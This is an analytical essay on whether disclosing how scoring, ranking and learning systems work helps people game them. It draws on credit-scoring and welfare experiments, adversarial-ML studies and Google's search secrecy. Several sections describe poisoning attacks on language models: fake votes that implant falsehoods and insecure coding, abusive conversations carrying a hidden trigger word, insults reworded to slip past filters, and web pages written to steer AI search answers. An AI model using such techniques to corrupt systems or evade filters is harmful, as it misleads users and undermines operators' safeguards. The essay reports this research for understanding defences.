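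The margins of error are wide, with a 95% range of roughly 11% to 35% for the standard rule and 1% to 18% for the robust one. The estimates also changed between versions of the paper. *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2020) reported losses of 23% under the standard rule and 8% under the robust one, from three targets. *Training Machine Learning to Anticipate Manipulation* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2023) reported 17% and 6% for all the targets together. In every version, the robust rule removed more than half of the loss.

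The effect also varied widely between targets. For income alone, publishing the standard formula raised the error by less than 4%, well within the margin of error. Björkegren and colleagues acknowledge that they favoured targets for which the standard and robust formulas differed, and that such targets tend to be more sensitive to gaming. The 23% average may therefore overstate the loss for a typical target.

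Other features of the experiment could have raised or lowered the figure. The researchers taught participants ways to change their phone use, to imitate what people might work out over a longer period, and nobody lost money or an account for gaming the scoring rule. But participants had only a week for each challenge and could earn at most about $10. They might have tried much harder for a larger prize.

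### Why the loss is an upper limit, and how to estimate it beforehand

The 9.3% figure compares a published robust rule with a secret rule that participants had little chance to work out. Björkegren and colleagues called their earlier figure of 8% an upper limit because people can game secret rules too. They cite a Bloomberg report of a fraudster who spent several months studying a digital lender's decisions with 30 SIM cards, worked out the algorithm, took $30,000 in a day and vanished.

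If people gradually learn a secret rule, its error rises, so switching to a published rule loses less accuracy. If the secret standard rule's error rose from $3.78 to $3.95 as users compared notes, for example, publishing the robust rule, with its error of $4.13, would add 18 cents of error instead of 35. The 35-cent limit applies only to this comparison. The loss could be larger with higher stakes, or after people have had years to study the published formula.

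An operator who publishes a formula to see what happens can't make it secret again. The Kenyan method offers a way to estimate the loss first:

1. Record how people behave when nothing depends on it.
2. Reward single behaviours at random rates and estimate the cost of faking each one.
3. Calculate the best robust rule from those costs.
4. Simulate how people would respond to that rule, and compare its error with that of the secret standard rule.

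The second step reveals that the operator can observe a behaviour, but not whether the formula uses it or how much it counts. The operator can also hide the few behaviours that matter by testing many that don't.

For the robust rule, the model predicted a loss of 9.8%, close to the 9.3% that the researchers observed. However, they finalised the cost estimates and one of the model's settings after the experiment, which makes the match weaker evidence. The 2020 version had predicted a loss of at most 4%, but the experiment found 8%. For the standard rule, the model predicted an error of $7.78 after publication, but the actual error was $4.64. An operator could probably rely on the method to pick the safer of two formulas, but shouldn't treat its estimate of the loss as exact.

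Random rewards for thousands of people are expensive, so the researchers also asked 171 people, including 13 experts, to guess how Kenyans would respond. The guesses correlated only weakly with the measured costs (0.30). Even so, in simulation, an income formula based on the guesses achieved about four-fifths of the improvement that the measured costs did. The guesses did not improve the formula for intelligence.

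### When Colombian officials learned the formula

In Colombia, officials interviewed households, and a formula turned the answers into a poverty score. Households on the poor side of a cutoff could receive welfare benefits, including health insurance. In *Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility*, Camacho and Conover (2011) studied how people manipulated this system over time.

Some manipulation began before local officials had the formula. Local politicians timed the interviews strategically, and the number of interviews rose around local elections. After the government gave local officials the formula, a sharp break suddenly appeared in the distribution of scores, exactly at the cutoff. An earlier draft of the study, Camacho and Conover (2010), reports that some households became eligible because their scores were lowered.

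Such a break is good evidence of manipulation because real poverty varies smoothly. If about 1,000 households would normally have each score near the cutoff, a count of 1,400 just on the eligible side and 600 just on the other suggests that someone moved about 400 of them across. Officials who know only that poorer households score lower might exaggerate a family's poverty by too much or too little. Officials who know the formula can change just enough answers to make the family eligible.

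The break was larger where mayoral elections were closer, which suggests that politicians were using benefits to win votes. Björkegren and colleagues, citing the Colombian study, put the manipulation at the equivalent of 7% of the national health and social security budget. They also quote the study's anecdotal reports of people hiding their assets and even borrowing and lending children.

The stakes were much higher in Colombia than in the Kenyan experiment, but the study design was weaker. The government did not release the formula to a random selection of officials, so other changes at the same time might have contributed to the break. Still, the timing and exact position of the break make the release a likely cause.

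The government had released the formula to its own local officials, who ran the programme. Limiting disclosure to insiders therefore protects a rule only if the insiders don't benefit from gaming it. Neither study shows what malicious strangers would do, since the people who gamed these rules already had a stake in the result.

People can also respond to much less than a full formula. In an Indonesian study that Björkegren and colleagues cite, officials added a question about flat-screen televisions to a census. That question alone led people to underreport ownership by 16% in a follow-up survey, presumably to look poorer.

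### Retraining on gamed behaviour

The Kenyan researchers built their formulas from data on normal behaviour and didn't retrain them on the behaviour that the published formulas provoked, as many real systems do. Björkegren and colleagues simulated what would happen if an operator published a standard rule, let people respond, retrained the rule and repeated the process.

Retraining can make a scoring rule alternate between the same signals. Suppose the rule relies on texts. People fake texts, so texts stop being informative and the retrained rule relies on calls instead. People then switch from faking texts to faking calls, which makes texts look informative again, and the next version of the rule goes back to relying on them.

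In one simulation designed to show how bad this can get, the standard rule's squared error was 0.25 on its training data and about 4,200 once people responded. Retraining cut the error to about 1,500, but the next round brought it back to 4,200, and the rule was still swinging after 1,000 rounds. The robust rule's error was about 7. Training on all past data instead of only the latest round reduced the swings but still did worse than the robust rule.

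Simulations based on the Kenyan estimates were much less dramatic. Retraining brought the standard rule close to the robust one after about four rounds, but the standard rule then got worse. The decline was small for income, but for intelligence the rule eventually became less accurate than it had been before any retraining.

In these simulations people fake their behaviour, but the operator always knows their true income or test score and can therefore tell when a behaviour has stopped being informative. Operators of many systems taught by the public lack this advantage. The operator of a chatbot that learns from votes, for example, may have no measure except the votes, so answers promoted by fake votes could look like an improvement.

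## How much an attacker's knowledge is worth in controlled tests

The people who gamed the Kenyan and Colombian formulas wanted a better result for themselves. Computer scientists study attackers who want to break a system by simulating them, varying how much they know about the target, and counting how often they succeed. The value of that knowledge varies widely. Telling attackers that an image classifier had a defence reduced its accuracy by about one percentage point at most. Knowing every feature that a malware detector used, instead of only some, raised attackers' success rate from 12% or less to 50%. Some attacks on chatbots needed little more than the knowledge that the chatbot learns from its users.

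### Practising on a stand-in

Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum (2026), in *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*, studied attackers who make a classifier mislabel a picture by altering it too slightly for people to notice. These attackers have no access to the target classifier, so they work out the alteration on a practice model of their own and hope it also fools the target.

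Fenaux and colleagues ran nine published attack methods on 181 models, using two standard image collections: CIFAR-10, with small pictures in 10 categories, and ImageNet, with photographs in 1,000. Some targets were defended, meaning their developers had made them harder to fool, for instance by training them to resist altered pictures. The attackers could also practise on either a defended or an undefended model. The table gives the share of pictures that the targets mislabelled, averaged over the nine methods.

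| Target | No attack | Attacker practised on undefended models | Attacker practised on defended models |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, undefended | 6.0% | 77.4% | 25.3% |
| CIFAR-10, defended | 12.3% | 14.8% | 20.4% |
| ImageNet, undefended | 24.2% | 57.4% | 31.3% |
| ImageNet, defended | 28.3% | 30.0% | 32.3% |

Attackers did better when their practice model matched the target, with both defended or both undefended. Matching improved results by at least 49 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 25 on ImageNet when the target was undefended. The gain was small for defended targets, where the least effective of the three defended practice models that Fenaux and colleagues tried beat the undefended ones by 4.61 points on CIFAR-10 and 1.71 on ImageNet.

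Individual methods varied around these averages. One of the strongest raised the error of defended CIFAR-10 models by only 3.4 points after practice on undefended models, but by 17.2 points after practice on a defended one. Against defended ImageNet models, however, the two weakest methods did slightly better after practice on undefended models.

The practice model didn't need the same defence as the target, and the strength of its defence made little difference. An attacker can therefore benefit from learning only that a defence exists. But having a defence matters far more than keeping it secret. A defended CIFAR-10 model mislabelled about 20% of pictures when attackers knew about the defence, compared with 77% for an undefended model whose attackers knew it had no defence.

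### What announcing a defence costs

Fenaux and colleagues compared two games to estimate how much harm disclosure does. In the simultaneous game, the operator and the attacker each choose a defended or an undefended model without seeing the other's choice. In the leader-follower game, the operator chooses first and announces the choice, and the attacker responds. The next table shows the share of ImageNet pictures mislabelled under one attack method. The attacker wants to raise this share, and the operator wants to lower it.

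| | Operator uses an undefended model | Operator uses a defended model |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker practises on an undefended model | 58.16% | 30.01% |
| Attacker practises on a defended model | 34.84% | 36.41% |

An operator who must announce one choice will pick the defended model. The attacker then practises on a defended model too, and the error is 36.41%.

An operator who can keep its choice of model secret does slightly better by varying it unpredictably. If the attacker practises on defended models, an undefended target makes fewer errors (34.84%) than a defended one. But if the operator uses undefended models too often, the attacker will switch to practising on those and raise their error rate to 58.16%. The best mixture uses an undefended model about 22% of the time, and the overall error rate is then 36.07% whichever kind of model the attacker practises on. Announcing the choice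 therefore raises the operator's error rate by 0.34 points.

The same attack method gave a different result on CIFAR-10, where disclosure did no harm because a defended model was the operator's better choice whatever the attacker did. Across all nine methods and both datasets, disclosure left the operator worse off in 11 of 18 cases, by 0.02 to 1.04 points. When the attacker could also choose the best method, the loss was 0.18 points on ImageNet and zero on CIFAR-10.

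Fenaux and colleagues conclude that even revealing that a model is defended can weaken it, and that operators benefit from hiding this. The numbers support this only weakly. In the game, the operator loses because disclosure means committing to one kind of model. An operator could instead announce the odds, 22% undefended and 78% defended, and hide only which model is running. An attacker who knew the odds would still get 36.07% either way, so announcing them would not hurt the operator. This would be like Kerckhoffs's principle of publishing the cipher and keeping the key secret, with the choice of model as the key.

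Disclosure also gives the attackers in the game little help because they already expect a defence. An attacker who wrongly assumed that the target was undefended would cause an error of only 30.01%, and an announcement would raise that by 6.4 points. Fenaux and colleagues found this kind of mistake among researchers who benchmark these attacks, who had practised only on undefended models. On defended CIFAR-10 models, the best attack did 3.7 times as much damage as the best attack practised only on undefended ones. Attackers can now learn this from the research, whatever an individual operator discloses.

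All of these are evasion attacks, which don't change the model. Poisoning a model is harder to plan, because the attacker must predict how training on their data will change it.

### Poisoning a malware detector with partial knowledge

*When Does Machine Learning FAIL?* (Suciu, Mărginean and colleagues, 2018) was an early attempt to measure how much different kinds of knowledge help a poisoner. FAIL stands for four things that limit an attacker: knowledge of the features a system uses, of its learning algorithm and of the instances (examples) it trains on, and leverage, which is the ability to change those features.

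In one test by Suciu and colleagues, the attacker has written a malicious Android app and wants a malware detector to let it through. The attacker takes harmless apps, adds a few of the malicious app's features, such as the permissions it asks for, and gets them into the detector's training data. The attacker can't choose their labels, but if antivirus programs still rate the apps as harmless, the detector learns to associate the added features with harmless apps. The researchers built thousands of such apps and submitted them to VirusTotal, a service that runs many antivirus programs. About 89% passed as harmless.

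The attacker could add at most 425 apps, or 0.5% of the training data. Suciu and colleagues ran 1,717 of these attacks under each set of restrictions. They also ran 100 attacks on an image classifier, each meant to get one chosen picture mislabelled, for example a dog as a cat.

| What the attacker did not know | Success against the malware detector | Success against the image classifier |
|---|---|---|
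| Nothing was hidden | 50% | 70% |
| Some of the features | 3–12% | 63–71% |
| The exact algorithm or its settings | 33–35% | 65–67% |
| Some or all of the training data | 21–29% | 62–69% |

Secrecy protected the malware detector, and hiding features protected it best. The detector checks each app for any of 545,333 features, so a practice model that includes only some of them is a poor copy. When attackers knew 60% of the features, their attack worked 77% of the time on their own practice model but only 12% of the time on the real detector. An attacker misled this way would waste a lot of effort, at least until they could test the attack on the real system.

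For the image classifier, secrecy made almost no difference. The attackers' practice networks represented pictures much as the target did, even when they were smaller or were trained on only the middle of each picture. Suciu and colleagues add that developers often use published network designs, which makes a good copy easier to build.

In this test, hiding the features hindered the attacker more than hiding the training data did. That complicates the advice of Huang and colleagues, who thought designers could more reasonably hope to keep training data secret, since features may be hard to hide. For a site that learns from the public, the nearest equivalent to features is the list of signals it uses. If the site uses many signals and outsiders can't easily guess them, naming the learning algorithm would probably give away less than publishing the complete list.

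Limiting what attackers could change worked even when they knew everything about the system. Suciu and colleagues tested a system that predicts which software flaws criminals will exploit, based on Twitter posts and public databases of flaws. Attackers could post tweets but couldn't edit the databases, and they succeeded only 6% of the time. Against a system that predicts data breaches, attackers who could influence few of the signals succeeded 5% of the time, compared with 63% for those who could influence more. A rule is therefore safer to publish if it draws on several independent sources and the public can influence only some of them. The Kenyan researchers' robust formula applied a similar idea by putting less weight on behaviour that was easy to fake.

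The systems in these tests are small by current standards, and the attackers had one fixed target and a single round of training. The percentages are therefore a poor guide to today's systems, but the contrast between the two classifiers suggests that no single figure for the value of secrecy applies to every system.

### Fake profiles on recommendation sites

Researchers have long run such tests for recommendation sites, because anyone who can open an account can add to the training data. Mobasher, Burke and colleagues point out in *An analysis of attack models and algorithm robustness* that operators can't readily tell attackers from ordinary users.

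Many of these sites use collaborative filtering, which predicts what a person will like from the ratings of people with similar tastes. An attacker opens accounts, makes them resemble those of real users, and uses them to give top ratings to the product being promoted. The more closely a fake account resembles a real person's account, the more it influences that person's recommendations.

Suppose Ana gave three films 5, 2 and 4 stars. A fake account with random ratings of 3, 4 and 4 has nearly the opposite pattern, so the site ignores that account when recommending films to her. If the attacker knows that the films average 4.5, 2.5 and 3.5 stars and copies those averages, the account's ratings closely resemble Ana's and those of many other people with ordinary tastes. Many sites display such averages next to each product.

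Lam and Riedl (2004), in *Shilling Recommender Systems for Fun and Profit*, count the effort of obtaining knowledge as part of an attack's difficulty, along with the number of fake accounts and obstacles such as tests that block automated sign-ups. They expected informed attacks to work better in general, and attacks designed for a particular algorithm to need fewer resources. But they gave their simulated attackers only broad statistics and other public information. In the simpler of their two attacks, 25 to 100 fake users rated films at random around an average of 3.6 stars, then gave the target film an extreme rating.

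One detail of the algorithm did matter. Practical recommenders give less weight to a similarity based on only a few shared ratings, so an earlier attack whose fake users rated too few items had failed against them. Lam and Riedl solved this by having each fake user rate every film on the site. An attacker who had never heard of the rule could do the same as a precaution, but hardly any real person rates every film, so an operator who looked for such accounts would find them easily.

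O'Mahony (2005), in *Recommender Systems*, found that these attacks could succeed even when the attacker knew little. Later researchers often assumed that attackers knew much more. *Spattack* (2025) criticises earlier work for giving attackers all or much of the history of who rated what, which real sites rarely reveal. Success rates from such studies probably overstate what outsiders can do.

Recent attacks assume less about the algorithm but still use data. In *IndirectAD* (2025), the attacker doesn't know how the recommender works but trains a substitute on part of the recommender's data. This is realistic because companies such as Amazon and Steam have published some of their datasets. The attacker in *AlignPoison* (2026) can see the catalogue, ask the site for recommendations and add a limited number of fake user histories. These link the promoted product to popular ones, which the attacker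 can identify from public lists of bestsellers or most-viewed videos.

*Retrieval-Augmented Review Generation for Poisoning Recommender Systems* (2025) explains why researchers have stopped assuming that attackers know the algorithm. Real recommenders may combine several methods and change often, so outsiders would struggle to learn the exact design, but they can easily collect product titles, pictures and descriptions. On sites that use recommenders, publishing user data may help attackers more than publishing a general account of the algorithm. Some of that data, such as a bestseller list, would be hard to hide because customers use it too.

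*Poisoning Attacks to Local Differential Privacy for Ranking Estimation* (2025) studied attacks that use fake reports to push an item up a popularity ranking. The rankings were built from user reports with noise added to protect privacy. Attackers who had only rough counts for each item did moderately worse than those with exact counts. Attacks based only on the order of the items and a rough range for the counts were also less effective, but still worked. A site that publishes positions without vote totals would therefore make manipulation somewhat harder.

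### Votes that change a chatbot for everyone

The attacker in Hillel and colleagues' experiments had even less to work with, only the prompts and votes available to an ordinary chatbot user.

Voting can reinforce only what the model already produces, so an attacker can't use it to promote a falsehood the model never states. A vote also changes little if the model always states the falsehood in reply to a certain prompt, because training can't make that reply much more likely. The attacker therefore wrote prompts that led the model to give a true or a false reply at random, and voted for the false ones. Small models gave the false reply in roughly half to two-thirds of cases. GPT-5, a much stronger model that Hillel and colleagues used only to check this step, did so in 43%.

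They then trained a model with 7 billion parameters on 2,000 examples, 200 from the attacker and the rest from ordinary feedback, and tested it without the special prompts. Before the attack, the model picked a false statement about an invented animal over a true one 5% of the time. After it, the model did so 51% to 65% of the time, depending on how the attacker had worded the prompts.

An insider who could put finished examples straight into the training data raised the figure to 97%. The insider's advantage came mainly from that access, which an outsider wouldn't gain from published facts about the system.

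The attack also worked with more plausible falsehoods, raising the model's preference for fake financial news from 34% to about 81%. With only 100 poisoned examples among 10,000 ordinary ones, the preference still reached 73%. Hillel and colleagues suggest that the attacker's votes all push training in one direction, while ordinary votes on unrelated subjects do little to counteract them.

The results were much weaker when the model had to answer in its own words. It wrote insecure code in 60% of its answers to programming questions. But it went back to its original answers about the invented animal and the news when trained on up to 5,000 examples, up to 40% of them poisoned. In a preliminary test with 5,000 poisoned examples out of 10,000, it gave poisoned answers only 16% of the time. Hillel and colleagues infer that it is easier to strengthen a habit the model already has, such as careless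 coding, than to teach it a new fact.

The training method mattered too. Most tests used a method that learns from single upvotes and downvotes. When Hillel and colleagues switched to one that learns from pairs of better and worse answers, the model chose the false statement about the animal in only about 11% of cases. They describe the two results as comparable, but the difference would surely matter to an attacker.

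So the same votes could be a serious attack on one service and nearly useless against another. An operator that discloses its training method might help attackers choose a target, even though the attack can be carried out without knowing the method.

### Teaching a chatbot to be abusive

Other chatbots learn from what people say to them. In *A First Look at Toxicity Injection Attacks on Open-domain Chatbots*, Weeks, Cheruvu and colleagues (2023) simulated a chatbot whose operator periodically retrains it on its recent conversations. The operator trains it only on the users' side of each conversation, so that it doesn't learn from its own mistakes. An abusive user's messages therefore become text that the chatbot learns to imitate.

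The tests used two small chatbots. One was a general language model trained on everyday dialogue, and the other was Facebook's BlenderBot, whose training had stressed empathy and other good conversational habits. Other chatbots played the ordinary users and the attackers, producing 24,000 conversations with each chatbot tested. The attackers made abusive remarks in 1% to 40% of the conversations.

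A few abusive conversations did little harm to polite users. When attackers abused the chatbot in 1% of conversations, at most 0.2% of its replies to harmless messages were offensive. When they abused it in 30% of conversations, that rate reached 22% for the simpler chatbot and under 8% for BlenderBot. Offensive messages provoked offensive replies much more easily. With attackers in 1% of conversations, the simpler chatbot's rate of offensive replies to such messages rose from 0.6% to as much as 14%.

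The attackers could also make the chatbot behave normally until someone used a trigger word, then turn abusive. At a 10% poisoning rate, the simpler chatbot gave offensive replies to about 75% of messages containing the trigger, but to only about 1% of other harmless messages. BlenderBot resisted this attack unless the attackers used repetitive insults, which an operator could more easily spot.

None of this required knowledge of the chatbot's design. Weeks and colleagues then added filters and compared attackers who ignored them with attackers who adapted. The adaptive attackers knew that the operator filtered offensive language but had no access to the operator's filter. They reworded their insults until a different, publicly available filter no longer flagged them. The table shows how often the chatbots replied offensively to offensive messages when attackers had poisoned 30% of conversations.

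| Operator's defence | Simpler chatbot: attackers ignore it | Simpler chatbot: attackers adapt | BlenderBot: attackers ignore it | BlenderBot: attackers adapt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.5% | 56.8% | 40.1% | 33.8% |
| Researchers' own filter on the training data | 5.9% | 36.7% | 2.2% | 15.8% |
| Perspective, a widely used public filter, on the training data | 10.9% | 31.0% | 10.8% | 13.1% |
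| Researchers' own filter on the training data and on replies | 5.4% | 18.2% | 1.0% | 13.7% |

Adapting raised the attack's success rate about sixfold, from 5.9% to 36.7%, against the simpler chatbot with a single filter. This effect is much larger than the one Fenaux and colleagues found for revealing that an image model is defended. However, attackers hardly need an announcement to guess that a chatbot company filters abusive language. They could also adapt just in case, since rewording the insults put them at little disadvantage when there was no filter.

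Secrecy about the filter's details offered some protection. When Weeks and colleagues tried the trigger-word attack on BlenderBot, only 16.5% of the insults reworded to get past a public filter also got past the operator's. When the operator's filter was applied to the training data, the trigger produced an offensive reply less than 3% of the time. An attacker who knew which filter the operator used could have tested the insults on it beforehand. For this kind of defence, an operator gives attackers little help by saying that it uses a filter, but could lose much of the protection by publishing the filter itself.

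### What the attackers had to be told

These attacks needed different kinds of information. The attackers who poisoned the malware detector relied on a nearly complete list of features, which an operator could try to keep secret. The attackers on recommendation sites used ratings and popularity lists that the sites publish for other reasons. The chatbot attackers needed to know only that votes or conversations feed into training, which companies often make public. Weeks and colleagues note that OpenAI has said it trains ChatGPT on users' conversations, and that the companion chatbot Replika does the same to personalise its replies. A company would find it hard to hide this from attackers without also hiding it from users who want to know what happens to their data.

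The researchers who designed the attacks knew a great deal, even though the attackers they simulated knew little. Hillel and colleagues trained the models themselves, so they could compare prompts, measure the results and try again. Fendley and colleagues observe that many data poisoning studies assume the attacker knows the victim's training procedure, which lets the attacker test an attack in advance. Someone attacking a commercial chatbot normally can't do this.

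Facts about the training method and timetable could therefore be more useful to a real attacker than the chatbot experiments suggest. The attacker could use them to build a realistic practice model and to know when to look for results. They would matter less where frequent retraining lets the attacker practice on the live system.

Publishing research can give attackers the researchers' advantage. Hillel and colleagues contacted the main chatbot companies to help them prepare defences, but anyone can now start from the prompts that worked best in the researchers' tests.

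The experiments also leave out the information that operators guard most closely, which is how they detect fake accounts. Weeks and colleagues studied conversations without modelling the accounts behind them. *IndirectAD* measured the effect of poisoned data but didn't test whether the fake accounts would get past a site's defences against abuse, and Hillel and colleagues couldn't examine the safeguards of commercial services. An attack that needs 200 votes is easy if one account can cast them all in an afternoon, but much harder if the operator quietly discards votes from accounts that behave oddly. Attackers would therefore gain a great deal from knowing what the operator counts as odd.

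## Search engines and review sites that kept their rules secret

Google and Yelp have long kept secret how they tell honest behaviour from fake, which is the kind of detail the chatbot experiments left out. Both companies depend on the public, since Google studies which pages people link to and click on, and Yelp publishes the reviews they write. People have made money by deceiving such sites for about two decades, so their history is the longest available test of how well secrecy protects such a system.

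### PageRank and the links people made to exploit it

Google began with a published rule for ranking pages. Earlier search engines relied heavily on the words in a page, which the page's owner controls. *The PageRank Citation Ranking* (1998), by Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, and two Stanford colleagues, proposed ranking pages by the links that point to them.

The method imagines a surfer who follows links at random and now and then jumps to a random page. A page's PageRank is the share of time the surfer spends there. If the web has *N* pages and the surfer follows a link with probability *d* (usually 0.85), the usual form of the formula is

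PR(*p*) = (1 − *d*)/*N* + *d* × Σ PR(*q*)/*L*(*q*).

The sum covers every page *q* that links to *p*, and *L*(*q*) is the number of links on *q*. A link counts for more if the page it comes from is important, and for less if that page links to many others.

The 1998 paper predicted that versions of the score tailored to individual users would be almost immune to commercial manipulation. To score well, a page would need a link from an important page or from many unimportant ones. Buying links costs money, but unimportant pages turned out to be very cheap to make.

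Suppose we multiply every score by *N*, so that the average page scores 1 and a page with no incoming links scores 0.15. A spammer creates 100 pages that link only to an online shop. Each passes on 0.85 × 0.15, or about 0.13, which raises the shop's score from 0.15 to 12.9. If the shop then links back to those 100 pages and nowhere else, the score circulates inside the group and the shop reaches 46.5. A shop without this scheme would need links from about 545 average pages, each with ten outgoing links, to reach the same score.

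Researchers call such a group a link farm. Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina (2005), in *Link Spam Alliances*, worked out which structures raise a page's score most and showed that spammers who connect their farms can all gain. The same researchers reported in *Web Spam Taxonomy* that web spam had recently "increased dramatically" and was making search results worse.

Link spam came after publication, but Google was also becoming far more popular, which made a high ranking worth more. And spammers may not have needed the formula. According to Search Engine Roundtable's *Link Spam Alliances Paper Shows Old School Techniques*, good link spammers no longer connected their pages to one another and simply collected links from as many pages as possible. In the example, someone who knows only that links count can raise the shop's score 86-fold, and someone who knows the formula well enough to add the links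 back can multiply it by a further 3.6.

One defence made fake links less useful without hiding the method. *Topical TrustRank* describes an algorithm called TrustRank, which starts from a list of reputable sites chosen by human experts and passes trust outward along links. The surfer now jumps only to sites on the list. The spammer's 100 pages start with no trust to pass on, so the shop scores zero unless a trusted site links to it, directly or through other sites. Publishing the formula would give a spammer little help, but publishing the list of trusted sites would be riskier because it would show which sites to bribe or hack.

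Google seems to have moved in a similar direction. The U.S. Department of Justice's *February 18, 2025 Call with Google Engineer HJ Kim* (2025), notes used as a trial exhibit, describes PageRank as a measure of distance from a known good source. PageRank is now only one input to a broader score for page quality.

### What Google kept quiet about clicks

Google now combines more than 100 basic signals to rank pages and has said little about how most of them work. Its spam policies describe forbidden practices, such as hiding text on a hacked page, but not how its software detects them. EU law exempts search engines from disclosing ranking details that would help people manipulate results.

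Google has also announced some of its ranking criteria. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *January 31, 2025 Call with Google Engineer Pandu Nayak* (2025), Google told website developers that pages designed for mobile phones would rank higher in searches from phones, and gave them a tool for making pages load faster. The easiest way to satisfy these criteria is usually to build a page that works well on a phone, so announcing them probably improved the web more than it helped spammers.

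Google guarded its use of clicks much more closely. A system called Navboost uses the most recent 13 months of data to count how often people in a given place, on a given type of device, click a particular page after a particular search. Kim also described a signal based on how long people stay on a page before returning to the results.

Near Media's *Clicks Do Impact Rankings, TikTok-Google Search, Yelp Reviews Survey* recounts that for years Google called claims that clicks affect rankings "myths". In 2023 the former Google engineer Eric Lehman testified in the US government's court case against Google for monopolising search. Government lawyers showed a slide from one of his presentations that told employees not to discuss the use of clicks. According to Search Engine Land, Lehman explained that "we try to avoid confirming that we use user data" in ranking. A Law360 report quoted by Near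 Media says the reason was fear that search marketers and others would try to influence the results.

In 2024 about 2,500 internal Google documents leaked. They listed data fields that separate good clicks from bad ones and record the longest visits, which supported the testimony. Google warned against drawing conclusions from incomplete information. Kim said the documents named parts of the ranking system but did not give the "curves and thresholds", meaning how far a page's score rises as a signal grows and where the rise begins.

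People had tried to manipulate clicks long before either disclosure. A patent application that Kim and colleagues filed in 2006 describes ranking pages by clicks and discusses safeguards against fraudulent clicks, such as ignoring users whose behaviour doesn't fit a model of normal use. In 2014 the search marketer Rand Fishkin asked Twitter followers to search for a phrase and click on a chosen result, and the page rose to the top within hours. This was a single demonstration without a control group, so something else could have raised the page. But it cost almost nothing, and Fishkin was right that clicks affected Google's rankings, which Google would not confirm at the time.

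The testimony reached people with a reason to use it. Search Engine Land's *How Google Search and ranking works, according to Google's Pandu Nayak* recommended the transcript of Nayak's testimony to search marketers as "a fascinating read". It is not known whether marketers then faked more clicks, because only Google could count fake clicks before and after the testimony.

Nayak said that, besides keeping its rules secret, Google avoids simply predicting clicks because they are "easily manipulated" and a poor guide to whether users are satisfied. Clicks can mislead even when nobody is manipulating them. An early signal compared how often people saw a link with how often they clicked it, which favoured whichever link was already ranked first. A Google engineer corrected the signal to allow for position.

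Secrecy did little to stop content farms, websites that mass-produced articles to attract visitors and show them advertisements. Kim recalled that they paid students 50 cents an article and published thousands of articles on each topic. One of Google's signals scored a page partly by how many others linked to it. The farms could exploit this without knowing the exact formula because articles and links were cheap. Google responded around 2008 by forming a team to measure page quality. In the 2025 call, Kim said that people still complain about quality and that AI has made the problem worse.

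### Would sharing Google's data help spammers?

In August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta ruled against Google in the monopoly case. As a remedy, the government wanted Google to share some of its data with competitors. In its *Memorandum Opinion* (2025), the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia granted part of the request.

| Data about each page in Google's index | Must Google share it? |
|---|---|
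| Its address, an identifier and a note of any duplicates | Yes |
| When Google first saw it and last visited it | Yes |
| Its spam score | Yes |
| A label for the type of device it suits | Yes |
| Its popularity score | No |
| Its quality score | No |

Approved competitors would receive a one-time snapshot of this information, and the public would receive none of it. Google must also share some of the search and click data it uses to build ranking models, but not the models themselves.

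Mehta excluded the quality score because it comes mostly from Google's engineering and the pages themselves, not from the user data that Google had gained through its illegal contracts. He excluded the popularity score because the evidence about it was too thin. He therefore didn't need to decide whether competitors could have used the scores to reverse engineer Google's ranking. He kept the spam score on the list because it would help competitors avoid wasting effort on worthless pages.

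Google objected. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Search Monopoly Appeal Legal Docs Mention Search Signals* (2026) quotes an affidavit in which Elizabeth Reid, the company's head of search, wrote that "fighting spam depends on obscurity" and argued that the scores could leak from a competitor. Spammers often buy or hack respectable websites and replace the content, and leaked scores would show them which pages Google considers low-risk.

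A leak could plausibly do harm this way, although spammers can already guess that pages near the top of Google's results have low spam scores. A single snapshot of the scores would also become less accurate as Google rescored pages. Reid's broader claim, that outside knowledge of a spam-fighting signal "eliminates the value" of the signal, is harder to accept. The chatbot filter that Weeks and colleagues tested still did some good after attackers adapted to it, although spammers with leaked scores would know more than those attackers did.

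Google's engineers gave reasons to doubt how much obscurity protects its ranking. Nayak said that a few hundred searches, with their results, would be enough to approximate certain Google signals. Nayak was describing how little data competitors would need to copy Google, but anyone can run that many searches. Spam detection may be harder to copy this way, because the pages it removes never appear in the results. Both engineers were speaking to an expert witness for Google with its lawyers present, so they had reason to stress how easily outsiders could exploit its data.

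Google filed notice of its appeal on January 16, 2026 (Mulholland, 2026, *Why we're appealing the DOJ Search distribution case*), and asked Mehta to suspend the data sharing during the appeal. It argued that sharing would also make fraud against advertisers harder to detect, according to MediaPost's *DOJ Fights Google's 'Premature' Request To Stay Antitrust Order*. The advocacy group Public Knowledge (2026) told the court that the data was not a trade secret and that the planned safeguards were robust.

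On May 7 Mehta refused the suspension as premature. He wrote that security safeguards and the choice of competitors were still "far from established" (MediaPost, *Judge Won't Immediately Pause Google Antitrust Order*). Google may ask again once a competitor is ready to receive data (Perlman, 2026, *Google Denied Early Bid To Pause Search Data Sharing Duties*). Reid's prediction about spam was therefore still untested.

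Both sides have appealed. In July the government argued that the remedies were too weak (MediaPost, *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court*, 2026), and in October Google asked the appeals court to throw out the monopoly verdict. The two sides jointly asked for a hearing as early as December 9, according to Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*. Google is also fighting an EU order to share search data, though its public objection concerns privacy. Schwartz (2026), in *Google Appeals European Commission's DMA Requirement To Share Search History Data*, quotes its complaint that the order lacks "sufficient anonymization".

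### AI answers that draw on live web pages

Many chatbots and search engines now look up web pages and write an answer from them. Someone who wants to change the answer can publish a page for the system to find, which is much quicker than planting text in the model's training data.

Some of this resembles ordinary search marketing. In *GEO* (2024), Aggarwal, Murahari and colleagues rewrote web pages and measured how prominently AI answers used them. Adding quotations, statistics and references could raise a page's visibility by up to 40%. Those additions might improve a page if the statistics are true, but a system that rewards them can't easily check whether the statistics are true.

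Other methods are plainly attacks. In *Adversarial Search Engine Optimization for Large Language Models*, Nestaas, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2025) got AI search tools from Bing and Perplexity to favour one product over its competitors by adding text to web pages. Each seller gains by doing this, but if they all do it, the answers get worse for everyone.

An attacker may need no technical skill. In February 2026 the BBC journalist Thomas Germain described publishing an invented ranking of technology reporters by their skill at eating hot dogs, with himself in first place. Within a day, ChatGPT and Google's AI tools were repeating the ranking, although Anthropic's Claude did not. Keeping the rule for choosing sources secret does little good when, as in this case, only one page covers the subject.

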